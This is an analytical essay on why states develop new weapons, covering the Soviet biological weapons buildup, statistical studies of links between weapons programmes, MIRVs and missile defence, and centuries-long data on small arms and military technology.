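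According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the United States finished destroying its stocks of biological weapons in mid-1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing them, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. An early British draft would also have banned research and allowed inspections, but CISSM notes that the version agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union left out both provisions.

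At the end of 1971, as the two governments were settling the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971, because the documents are still secret. At its peak the Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people, nearly 20 times as many as the American programme had. It used new genetic engineering methods to try to make diseases more useful as weapons.

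Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did the most to bring this about. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the top Soviet leadership), feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Several former weapons scientists thought he had little interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to get money for his field. He is credited with saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was Ovchinnikov's main ally in the armed forces.

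Nuclear weapons influenced the Soviet decision in two opposite ways. Some defence officials argued, much as the Americans had, that a country with so many nuclear weapons did not need biological ones, but they lost the argument. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled his proposal on a physicist's letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons, and wanted a similar commitment of money and people. The story of the letter comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989 and had heard about the proposal from friends.

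The Soviet attitude to chemical weapons was similarly mixed. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior military planner, recalled that chemical weapons had "lost their significance" once nuclear weapons existed. He said the Soviet Union still matched the American weapons because it could not let the United States be superior in them. Saturation may therefore stop a state from building more weapons if it looks only at its own needs, but not if it also compares itself with a rival.

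### What Soviet leaders believed

Soviet officials justified the programme by claiming that the American one had never ended. Zilinskas and the historian Milton Leitenberg interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had been told this at KGB briefings. The usual story was that the American government had closed its own laboratories but moved the work to universities and companies. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial.

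It is harder to know whether Soviet leaders believed the story themselves. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the American programme was over, but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. Soviet leaders also had a long record of inventing such charges. CISSM points out that Central Committee documents from 1953 describe the accusations of American germ warfare in the Korean War as fraudulent. Soviet officials' statements to their scientists are therefore poor evidence of what the officials believed.

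*Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the United States used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans, to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises their book. They think it may have strengthened Soviet officials' existing belief in such a programme.

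The deception probably did not start the expansion. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for four decades, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting more. The United States also had a real programme until November 1969, so there was no closure for false reports to hide before then, and the Soviet decision may already have been under way. The evidence for a smaller effect is better. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports the two historians' finding that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing so.

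Knowledge from the abandoned American programme also gave the Soviet one some technical help. During the 1970s the United States declassified many documents about its old weapons, and FAS notes that one Soviet device closely resembled an American design described in the documents.

The Soviet expansion is hard to explain if states arm mainly in response to each other. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union responded by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the United States also led the world in genetic engineering, and Soviet generals expected it to use the new science for weapons. That fear meant American civilian research helped drive the Soviet programme, as an enemy weapon usually would.

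### Do nuclear weapons replace the others?

The American and Soviet governments drew opposite conclusions from owning nuclear weapons, which raises the question of which response is more common. In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) studied how nuclear, chemical and biological programmes were related between 1945 and 2000. They recorded whether each country pursued or possessed each kind of weapon in each year, which gave more than 7,000 observations. By their count, 33 states pursued chemical weapons at some point and 31 possessed them, while 16 pursued biological weapons and 11 possessed them.

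They then estimated how the chance of starting a new programme depended on the weapons a country was already pursuing or possessed. This chance is called the hazard, h, and in a model of this kind it has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a comparable country without the other weapon, and x is 1 if the country has it and 0 if not. The number e^β is the hazard ratio. If a country has a 1 percent chance of starting a chemical programme this year, a hazard ratio of 8 raises it to about 8 percent. A ratio below 1 means the chance falls. The table shows the ratios from the simplest version of the model, which Poor Toulabi reproduced from the original data.

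| What the country already has | Starting a nuclear programme | Starting a chemical programme | Starting a biological programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | – | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear weapons | – | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Chemical programme | 19.9 | – | 14.7 |
| Chemical weapons | 38.2 | – | 24.1 |
| Biological programme | 2.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Biological weapons | 2.6 (not significant) | Almost 0 | – |

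Most of the ratios are well above 1, so a state that pursues one of these weapons is more likely to pursue another. But states that already have nuclear weapons almost never start a chemical or biological programme. Most results were similar when Horowitz and Narang controlled for factors such as wealth, alliances, treaties and unrest at home, although the link from a nuclear programme to a biological one was no longer statistically significant.

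The two findings can both be true because they concern states at different stages. A state that feels threatened may look for any powerful weapon it can get. Once it has nuclear weapons, it may feel safe enough not to seek others. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, saw this as support for the popular idea that chemical and biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb".

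Poor Toulabi found a serious problem with the second finding. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every state that acquired nuclear weapons already had chemical ones, so it could not start a chemical programme afterwards. The lack of later chemical programmes therefore does not show that nuclear weapons discourage states from seeking chemical ones. Most nuclear states already had biological weapons too, and many kept their chemical and biological weapons for years after building the bomb.

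The data were also unreliable. Horowitz and Narang relied heavily on American government allegations and on lists that repeated them. For example, they recorded Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although American investigators had concluded that it destroyed them in 1991. Poor Toulabi built a new dataset with far fewer programmes and ran the same tests. Owning nuclear weapons no longer had a significant effect on whether a state started a chemical or biological programme. The hazard ratio for starting a chemical programme was 2.4 instead of almost zero, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. The new test therefore removes the evidence for substitution but does not show that substitution never happens.

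The first finding held up better. Chemical and biological programmes were even more closely linked in the new data, and states with chemical weapons were still about 28 times as likely to start a nuclear programme in the simplest model. This may not mean that one weapon leads to a worse one, because a dangerous neighbour, an ambitious leader or a strong chemical industry could lead a state to want both. The models measured such things only crudely, using the number of land borders, for instance, to represent how threatened a country was. There are also very few cases to compare, as Horowitz and Narang's data included only six countries that pursued nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time.

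Even if the link were causal, it would concern the spread of weapons rather than their discovery. A state with chemical weapons that starts a nuclear programme is usually trying to copy a bomb that others invented decades earlier. The method also misses improvements within an existing programme. Horowitz and Narang recorded the Soviet Union as having biological weapons in every year from 1945, so their data do not show the great expansion of the 1970s. A study of this kind would also miss the change from chlorine to mustard gas, since both are chemical weapons.

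Many states also wanted these weapons for purposes that a nuclear bomb could not serve. Iraq used gas against mass infantry attacks in its war with Iran, and the white minority government of Rhodesia wanted poisons for assassinations and for fighting guerrillas. In a separate analysis of why programmes begin, Poor Toulabi found that states reacting to a foreign threat usually faced a rival with chemical or biological weapons or a stronger conventional army, and seldom faced a nuclear-armed rival.

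### China's alternative to nuclear threats

A state can also rely less on nuclear weapons. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that China uses newer weapons (cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons, and accurate conventional missiles) to pressure its enemies without threatening to use nuclear weapons first. She calls this strategic substitution.

Cunningham told The Wire China that two crises led China to this approach. The first was the confrontation over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, which convinced Chinese leaders that a future war might involve the United States. Feasibility studies for anti-ship missiles began to appear in 1997, and China soon greatly expanded its missile force opposite Taiwan. The second crisis was the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the US government called an accident. Jiang Zemin, China's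 leader, ordered the armed forces to strengthen the country's defences, and they looked for quick solutions and chose cyber and anti-satellite weapons.

This was a reaction to a stronger rival, but it did not lead to a more destructive weapon. China already had hydrogen bombs, and threatening to use them over Taiwan would have risked a catastrophic war. China could more plausibly carry out threats to use the newer weapons. Koubi's model allows for this kind of response, since states in the model benefit from any form of advantage.

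Cunningham draws on speeches, memoirs, military teaching materials and more than a year of research in China, which together provide more direct evidence than a statistical correlation. The evidence is strongest on why China built the new weapons. It is harder to show that China would otherwise have relied more on nuclear threats, because its restrained nuclear policy is much older than either crisis. The Chinese government also does not officially admit to having offensive cyber or anti-satellite weapons, which limits what researchers can learn from its documents.

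China's nuclear arsenal has grown recently. If the newer weapons fully replaced nuclear ones, China would have little reason to build hundreds more warheads. Cunningham replies that a larger arsenal need not mean a more threatening policy, and she sees little evidence that China is planning one. A state might want more warheads just to ensure that some survive an attack. Substitution may therefore have changed how China plans to use its nuclear weapons without limiting how many it builds.

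The newer weapons could also make nuclear war more likely, even though they are less destructive. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an enemy that attacked them might destroy nuclear weapons by mistake. Nuclear forces also depend on satellites and computer networks, which the newer weapons are designed to attack. Cunningham expects China to rethink its approach only if another crisis shows that these weapons give it too little leverage, and one option would then be to rely more on nuclear threats.

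## Do new weapons come from rivals' moves or from laboratories and contractors?

Soviet officials defended their germ weapons programme as an answer to an American one, but a biochemist who wanted money for his field had done much to expand it. Foreign threats and domestic ambitions often appear together like this, and scholars have argued for decades about which starts new weapons programmes. If rivalry does, a state might lose interest in new weapons when its rival disarms, but if laboratories and contractors do, the search could continue without any rival.

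### The competing explanations

Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, gave the best-known account of the action-reaction theory, which holds that states develop weapons mainly in response to one another. In September 1967 he warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (quoted in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). If the United States built a heavy defence against missiles, he expected the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to cancel it out. In the same address, the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (McNamara, 1967), he said planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". Because weapons take years to build, this means responding to weapons a rival does not yet have but might build. Such planning is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since an official can describe almost any weapon as a reply to something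 the rival might do.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thought reaction to rivals described the Soviet Union much better than the United States. In *How technology fuels the arms race* (1988), he argued that American weapons start with scientists and engineers in government laboratories and private firms, who see what they could build and then look for allies among officers, officials and members of Congress. A foreign threat helps them mostly later, when they need to justify the funding. In the Soviet Union, the initiative came from the top. Secrecy and rigid hierarchy discouraged new ideas, but Soviet leaders could concentrate enormous resources on answering an American weapon and mass-producing the result. The biochemist Ovchinnikov is a partial exception, though those leaders already listened to him.

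James Kurth, another political scientist, pointed out in a 1973 article, "Why We Buy the Weapons We Do", that the United States depended on a few large aerospace production lines. When one was finishing a big contract, the government usually gave it another for a similar product. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative. Officials wanted to keep skilled teams together, and members of Congress wanted to keep jobs in their districts. Mary Kaldor argued in *The Weapons Succession Process* (1986) that battle determines what armies demand in wartime, but that suppliers have much more influence over how weapons change in peacetime. Both arguments explain elaborate new versions of familiar weapons better than they explain something as new as the atomic bomb.

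The strategist Albert Wohlstetter doubted that there was a strategic arms race. In the 1970s he compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that after the imaginary missile gap the forecasts had usually been too low. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling. We would not expect a country in a frantic arms race to underestimate its rival and cut its spending.

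Official documents support his point about the forecasts. In November 1965 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 250 SS-11 missiles by mid-1968. A year later it expected 320 to 400, according to the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. But low forecasts show only that the United States did not overreact in those years. It had already built a very large force, partly because of the missile gap, and could afford to spend less.

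Colin Gray, a strategist, agreed with much of this but thought that rivals did react to each other in some ways. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982), he argued that Soviet forces followed five-year plans and their own inertia, so that the Soviet war machine "lumbers rather than thrusts and parries". He thought that a large change in one country's defence budget would eventually affect the other's, and that engineers would adjust the details of a weapon to get past particular enemy systems, but that the decision to build a major new weapon usually had other causes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that Gray helped to found, has revived this argument to answer critics who blame American weapons for starting arms races.

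### Checking the dates

The timing of a weapons programme's growth can help show whether a rival's move caused it. Most of the early growth in the American long-range missile programme came before Sputnik, the event usually associated with it. *The Role of Scientific Research in Weapon Development* puts American spending on intermediate and intercontinental missiles at $14 million in fiscal year 1954 and $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, had helped hold back funding because he thought such missiles would be impossible for many years. By 1954 designers expected to make hydrogen bombs light enough for a missile to carry. Reports of Soviet missile work also mattered, but the hydrogen bomb had plainly made long-range missiles more practical.

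Spending on missile defence fits the reaction theory better. The US Army began its first system, Nike-Zeus, in fiscal year 1955 and spent only $12.2 million on it in three years. After Sputnik, annual spending rose to $66 million and then $237 million.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

In the 1960s, the United States developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which are separately aimed warheads carried on a single missile. The timing does not fit well with the usual explanation, which is that the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow and the United States responded with enough warheads to overwhelm it.

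| Date | Missile defence | Multiple warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | United States begins Nike-Zeus | |
| 1961–62 | United States designs a better system, Nike-X | American planners find more targets than missiles |
| 1964 | Soviet Union displays its Galosh interceptor | United States decides to develop MIRVs for land and submarine missiles |
| 1966 | Soviet Union is building Galosh sites around Moscow | United States enlarges its Minuteman missile to carry them |
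| 1967 | United States announces a limited defence | McNamara reveals MIRVs to the public |
| 1970–71 | | United States deploys MIRVs |
| 1972 | Treaty restricts missile defences | |
| 1975 | | Soviet Union deploys MIRVs |

John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1968 that the idea for MIRVs had come from targeting. Planners in 1961 and 1962 had counted more targets than the Minuteman force had missiles, and splitting each missile's payload would cover them more cheaply. They had found only afterwards that the same idea worked against missile defences. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said a year later that Congress had been funding the research before anyone knew about Galosh. Milton Leitenberg quotes both men in *The Origin of MIRV*. Wohlstetter also told the Senate in 1969 that MIRVs were not a reaction to missile defence, as Krepon recounts in *Why MIRV?*.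 A missile that only had to get through a defence could scatter its warheads around one target, whereas aiming them separately is useful for hitting more targets.

Technology made the idea practical at the same time. According to a declassified 1976 history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, 1962 was the key year. Laboratories had designed hydrogen bombs small enough for several to fit on a Minuteman missile, and rocket engineers had built upper stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. Such a stage became the "bus" that carries the warheads and releases them one by one.

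The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, at first preferred one large warhead per missile, and civilian officials reportedly had to persuade them otherwise. In November 1963 the Navy had permission to design a new submarine missile that would get through defences around cities. An Air Force contractor proposed separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) in the summer of 1964, and that November the Pentagon told the Navy to include them. So the likely spread of Soviet defences influenced the submarine missile, Poseidon, even if it did not produce the idea of MIRVs. McNamara also had reason to like MIRVs because they let him offer the generals more warheads instead of the extra missiles they wanted.

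The list of targets grew long largely because American planners wanted to destroy Soviet forces as well as cities. Many of the targets were Soviet missile and air bases, but the list's growth is hard to explain as a reaction to Soviet moves, because in the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many missiles and bombers able to reach the other side.

MIRVs were more destructive only by some measures. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, compared ten 50-kiloton warheads with a single 10-megaton warhead in testimony to Congress in 1967. The ten smaller warheads could destroy ten times as many airfields and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many missile silos. By the scaling rule for blast, however, their combined blast area would be only about 29 percent of the larger warhead's.

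### Changing reasons

Officials later gave several incompatible accounts of why the United States had MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Congress in 1972 that MIRVs began as a hedge against missile defence. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, said the United States would not deploy them if there were no Soviet defence to penetrate, which contradicts Laird. Foster had also suggested they would be useful in arms talks. Krepon thinks advocates tried out many reasons to see which worked best.

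The 1972 treaty is a better test than anything they said. It limited each country to a very small missile defence, which removed most of the threat that MIRVs were supposed to overcome, yet the United States kept deploying MIRVs. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, recalled, "We did not really consider giving them up." Schlesinger argued that the Soviet Union might break the treaty. That risk would have made it reasonable to convert a few missiles, but the United States had converted 550 of its 1,000 Minuteman missiles by the mid-1970s, which is hard to explain as a precaution against a defence that barely existed.

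Herbert York, the physicist who defended the advice against the hydrogen bomb, concluded that hardly anyone could have stopped MIRVs. His study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *The Origins of MIRV* (1973), traces several independent lines of work on satellites and missiles that led to them. If an official had blocked one line, engineers would have reached MIRVs by another.

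Leitenberg replied that York had confused being able to build a weapon with deciding to deploy it. The satellite work made MIRVs easier to build, but military planners were already asking for them, and without that request the technology might have been used only in space. He pointed out that early Soviet probes to Venus had released a second vehicle from orbit, yet the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs until 1975. Military services also suppress technology that threatens a project they favour. According to Garwin, the US Air Force repeatedly cancelled an air-launched cruise missile because it competed with a new bomber. Leitenberg has the better argument about deployment, although York may still be right that several groups would have invented the device.

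Kurth's theory fits the contracts well. Lockheed built the Polaris submarine missile and then its successor Poseidon, while Boeing assembled each version of Minuteman. The theory helps explain why both firms received new missiles to work on, but not why those missiles carried several warheads. A new missile with one warhead would have kept the factories just as busy.

### The defence that nobody could stop proposing

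A government can resist its own armed forces for a long time, as the American government did over missile defence. In 1959 the Army proposed 120 batteries of Nike-Zeus missiles at a cost of $13 billion to $14 billion, but President Eisenhower limited the programme to research. McNamara also refused for years to deploy a system, arguing that the Soviet Union could cheaply overwhelm any defence. Research continued under both men, and by the middle of 1967 the United States had spent about $4 billion on it and the military had a much better system to propose.

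The Joint Chiefs cited Soviet defences, particularly a system known as Tallinn, as a reason to deploy Nike-X. American intelligence could not at first tell whether Tallinn was meant to stop missiles, bombers or both. The State Department's Office of the Historian notes that analysts later judged it weak and no serious threat to American retaliation. Uncertainty about Soviet defences therefore helped people who already wanted Nike-X.

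In September 1967 McNamara gave in. In the same speech in which he warned about action and reaction, he announced a limited missile defence and justified it by pointing to China. A month earlier Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, had told President Johnson about the plan for a "Chinese-oriented" system, adding that it would also protect American missiles from a Soviet attack (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, 1967). Pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs probably explains the timing better than anything China had done. Halperin's *The Decision to Deploy the ABM* treats the decision as a matter of bureaucratic and domestic politics.

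McNamara had predicted that an American missile defence would force the Soviet Union to build more missiles. The Soviet Union did build many more, but the United States completed only one defence site, which operated for a few months in the mid-1970s. Gray took this as evidence that Soviet planners had wanted a large force anyway. He may be right, but until 1972 they had good reason to expect a bigger American defence, so the buildup could also have been a response to that expectation.

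### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project is a purer case of reaction to a rival, because it began before there was any nuclear weapons industry to lobby for it. American military science had been tiny a generation earlier. When the American Chemical Society offered its help in the First World War, the secretary of war declined because his department already had a chemist. In 1939, refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard gave the warning about nuclear weapons. Scientists took the initiative, as Evangelista's theory would suggest, but they did so because they feared that Germany would build such weapons.

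Germany was not close to building a nuclear bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. Its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission captured documents in Strasbourg that showed how little the programme had achieved.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the threat of a German bomb had gone. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Fear of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but the project, which by then had more than 100,000 workers, did not slow down. The war with Japan gave the other scientists a new purpose, and many wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

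### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in a speech in March 1983, does not fit Evangelista's theory neatly, because Reagan imposed the goal from above and the laboratories then competed for the money. Edward Teller had lobbied for new defensive weapons, but on the morning of the speech Pentagon officials told a Senate committee that such exotic technology was a long way off and held little promise.

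The Soviet Union approved a large package of research projects in 1985. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces who has studied internal Soviet documents, found that weapons designers had been promoting many of these projects for years. One was Skif, a laser battle station that had been in development since the 1970s. A test model failed to reach orbit in 1987. Soviet designers, like American ones, could use a foreign threat to win support for ideas they already had.

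Soviet leaders soon saw that defeating the American system with decoys, improved missiles and anti-satellite weapons would be cheaper than copying it. Podvig concluded that the initiative complicated arms control and did not persuade the Soviet Union to give up on ballistic missiles. Some of the Soviet projects outlasted both the initiative and the Soviet Union. Avangard, a manoeuvring nuclear glider that Russia put into service in 2019, goes back to a 1980s Soviet project meant to evade a defence that the United States never built.

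### Who has the ideas?

Histories of single weapons can't show how much it matters whether a government asks for a particular invention or lets firms suggest one. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied a US Air Force grant programme that did both at the same time. In its Conventional competitions, the Air Force asked small firms for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In its Open competitions, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

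Evaluators scored each proposal, and the money available determined the score needed to win a grant. A firm just above the cutoff should be very similar to one just below it, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant. Howell and colleagues used this method to study 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such a grant before.

Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the grant programme by 11.4 percentage points, of getting a patent by 8.9 points, and of attracting venture capital by about 12 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although their initial grants were three times as large, at about $150,000. They did seem to increase a firm's chance of winning more grants from the same kind of programme, which resembles the cosy relationship that Kurth described.

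Open competitions attracted younger firms, which might have done better anyway. But the benefit was similar among 507 firms that had previously applied to the Conventional programme, with an effect on military contracts of 15.1 points. The estimates are imprecise, and a later contract need not be for the technology in the original proposal. The results still support the bottom-up account, because the military gave contracts to firms whose ideas it had not known to ask for. Anduril, a maker of military drones and software, won its first government contract through an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

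Draca (2013), in *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, measured how military purchases affect innovation by matching American military contracts from 1966 to 2003 with the patents and research spending of publicly listed firms. A firm might win contracts because it is inventive, so Draca also used changes in total military spending on the products each firm already specialised in. For example, a missile maker gains when the government decides to buy more missiles, regardless of what that firm has done.

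When a firm's military contracts rose 10 percent, its patents and its own research spending each rose about 0.7 percent. These increases are small, but the military budget can change a lot. In the early years of Reagan's build-up, military purchases accounted for 11.4 percent of the increase in patenting and 6.5 percent of the increase in research spending, though they made up only about 4 percent of the firms' sales.

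Draca's description of how the Pentagon buys weapons partly supports Kurth. Firms compete hard to design a new system because the winner can expect later contracts without competition. But Draca found no evidence that firms in concentrated industries could tilt military spending towards their own products. This counts against the idea that contractors control the whole budget, though it does not rule out that some individual contracts are meant to save a factory.

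Neither study measures destructiveness. A patent may be for a coating, a radio or a better engine, and designs for the most dangerous weapons are secret. The grants that Howell and colleagues studied included no classified projects. The two studies show that money and freedom can produce more military inventions, but they don't show that those inventions will kill more people. Rivalry also remains part of the explanation. Draca could use Reagan's build-up as a test because its main causes lay outside the firms, in events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A foreign threat can enlarge the budget, and firms and laboratories can then decide much of what is developed with the money.

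### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the whole United States, which he later named Golden Dome. In the order he cited rivals' more advanced missiles and presented the plan as a return to Reagan's unfinished project. In May Trump put the cost at $175 billion, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan's space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. By December the Missile Defense Agency had qualified more than 1,000 firms to compete for work worth up to $151 billion.

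Russia and China called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. That October, Putin announced tests of the Poseidon torpedo and of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He had unveiled both in 2018, so their development began before Golden Dome, even though they look like ways around it. In 2018 he described them as an answer to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

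Missile defence has also affected arms control. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving both countries legally free to put more warheads on their existing missiles. It will take years to learn whether they do so because of Golden Dome, and both had other reasons to want that freedom.

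China's expansion is equally hard to attribute. It was building hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, well before Trump's order, though it had long complained about earlier American defences. Chinese supporters of multiple warheads often say that China needs them to get through those defences. A book review in The Strategist, *Mo' MIRVs, mo' problems*, reports that this justification does not hold up well. It also calls for caution because American officials in the 1960s used missile defence to justify warheads that they wanted for other purposes.

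### If the rival disappeared

The end of the Cold War suggests that invention slows a little but continues when a state loses its main rival. American military purchases fell to their lowest level of the period in the mid-1990s, and Draca estimates that the cuts reduced the growth in firms' patenting and research by around 2 percent. The office that ran the Strategic Defense Initiative also outlasted the Soviet Union. It took a new name in 1993, turned to the threat from smaller countries, and later became the Missile Defense Agency, which is now working on Golden Dome.

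The laboratories left over from the Manhattan Project likewise went on to design the small hydrogen bombs that made MIRVs possible. A treaty can remove a rival's weapons without closing such laboratories or giving their staff other work. But the laboratories depend on public money, and their largest funding increases came when Americans felt threatened. Without a convincing enemy, they would probably produce new weapons more slowly.

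Supporters of a new weapon may also justify it by pointing to an enemy threat. The United States worked for about fifteen years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, and in 1958 there were repeated reports that the Soviet Union was already flying one. The reports were false, but the project continued until the Kennedy administration cancelled it.

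## What do centuries of data on weapons show?

Historians study the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs because these weapons were important, so these cases can't show how often one weapon leads to another. A few researchers have instead scored large numbers of weapons across centuries. They find enormous improvement, often at an increasing pace, but it is much harder to tell from such data whether earlier weapons caused the improvement.

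### Eight centuries of small arms

In *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), US Army researchers Kott, Perconti and Leslie compared more than 120 weapons that one foot soldier could use, from medieval bows to assault rifles. Nearly all were Western European or American. The researchers wanted a measure that rises steadily over time, as computing power does under Moore's law. Projectile energy did not meet that test. By their figures, it rose from about 110 joules for an arrow from a longbow of 1180 to about 3,350 for a ball from an eighteenth-century Brown Bess musket, then fell to about 1,660 for a bullet from a modern M27 rifle.

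They therefore combined four properties into one score:

F = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

Here V is the projectile's speed in metres per second, D the effective range in metres, M the projectile's mass in kilograms and R the number of shots per minute. Doubling the range multiplies the score by five, while doubling the rate of fire raises it by only 31 percent. Kott and colleagues chose the weights that brought the scores closest to a regular curve, without using evidence about wounds or deaths. They left open whether the resulting score measures performance at all.

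They tried five curves. With constant percentage growth, time explained 94.2 percent of the variation in the (logarithmic) scores. Three curves with steadily accelerating growth explained between 95.0 and 95.5 percent. The last curve, which has constant growth but a sudden change of pace in 1832, explained 96.1 percent. Kott and colleagues preferred one of the accelerating curves:

log₁₀ F = 1 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)²

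The table applies both formulas to some of their weapons.

| Weapon | Year | Score | Value on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | 1180 | 29 | 10 |
| Handgonne (an early hand-held gun) | 1350 | 5 | 15 |
| Harquebus | 1455 | 70 | 35 |
| Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| Berdan rifle | 1870 | 21,000 | 52,000 |
| M27 assault rifle | 2008 | 1.1 million | 2.5 million |

The actual scores rose much less smoothly than the curve. The handgonne scored about a sixth as much as the longbow, and several weapons' scores differ from the curve by a factor of two or three. These differences barely affect the fit because scores rise almost 40,000-fold from the longbow to the M27.

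Guns required gunpowder and metal tubes, which bowmaking didn't provide. So if the trend really does continue smoothly from bows to guns, the main reason can't be that each weapon supplied the technology for the next. A lasting demand for longer range would explain the trend better, and so would general progress in chemistry and metalworking. But some of the smoothness comes from the choice of weights.

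The curve with a break in 1832 fits slightly better than the preferred curve, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. But its average error was larger in three forecasting tests, in which Kott and colleagues set the weights using only the weapons known by 1800 or by 1900. The break falls during the Industrial Revolution, in a period when the percussion cap, the Minié bullet and the Dreyse breech-loading rifle appeared. We can't tell from the data whether small arms followed one accelerating trend for 800 years or two slower trends separated by industrialisation.

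Kott and colleagues also used their curve to forecast that the best score would rise roughly sixfold by 2050. They found that plausible improvements would add up to almost exactly that, mostly through computerised aiming that extends a rifle's effective range. Kott later extended the approach to 195 weapon systems, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Data Used for the ARL Paper* (2019). The U.S. Army's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* quotes him warning that such a regularity "should be taken with a degree of caution".

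### From the Stone Age to the Industrial Revolution

A curve over time shows that weapons improved, but it doesn't explain why. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) tested several competing explanations. They used Seshat, a databank of world history, to follow 373 societies in 35 regions over almost 10,000 years. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used on a large scale, including metals, projectile weapons, hand weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined these records into a single score.

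One of the theories they tested has a simple equation:

dT/dt = kNT

T is the level of technology, N is the world's population and k is a constant. A larger population has more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to build on. This is the simplest form of the claim that inventions lead to more inventions. Technology grows exponentially if the population stays constant, but if the population also grows, technology grows faster than exponentially, much like the curve Kott and colleagues preferred.

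Turchin and colleagues then looked for what best predicted a region's score a century later. The table gives the effects in standardised units so that their sizes can be compared.

| Predictor | Effect on the score a century later |
|---|---|
| The region's own earlier score | 1.043 |
| The square of that score | −0.175 |
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Cultural similarity to regions with high scores | 0.037 |
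| Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |

A region's earlier score is by far the best predictor of its later score, but this is weak evidence that weapons lead to new weapons, because a society with iron swords in one century usually still has them in the next, even if it has invented nothing. The squared score has a negative effect, which means that growth slows at high levels, perhaps partly because the list includes only 46 technologies.

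The effect of iron and cavalry is more informative. Turchin and colleagues connect it to the peoples of the Eurasian steppe, who combined riding with powerful bows and iron-tipped arrows. Farming societies within their reach adopted cavalry and developed better armour, crossbows and fortifications. The result was essentially the same when the researchers removed metals and animals from the score, so it does not come just from counting iron and horses twice. This is some of the best statistical evidence that one military technology can lead to others. But iron was also used for axes and ploughs, so part of its effect may have come through farming and population.

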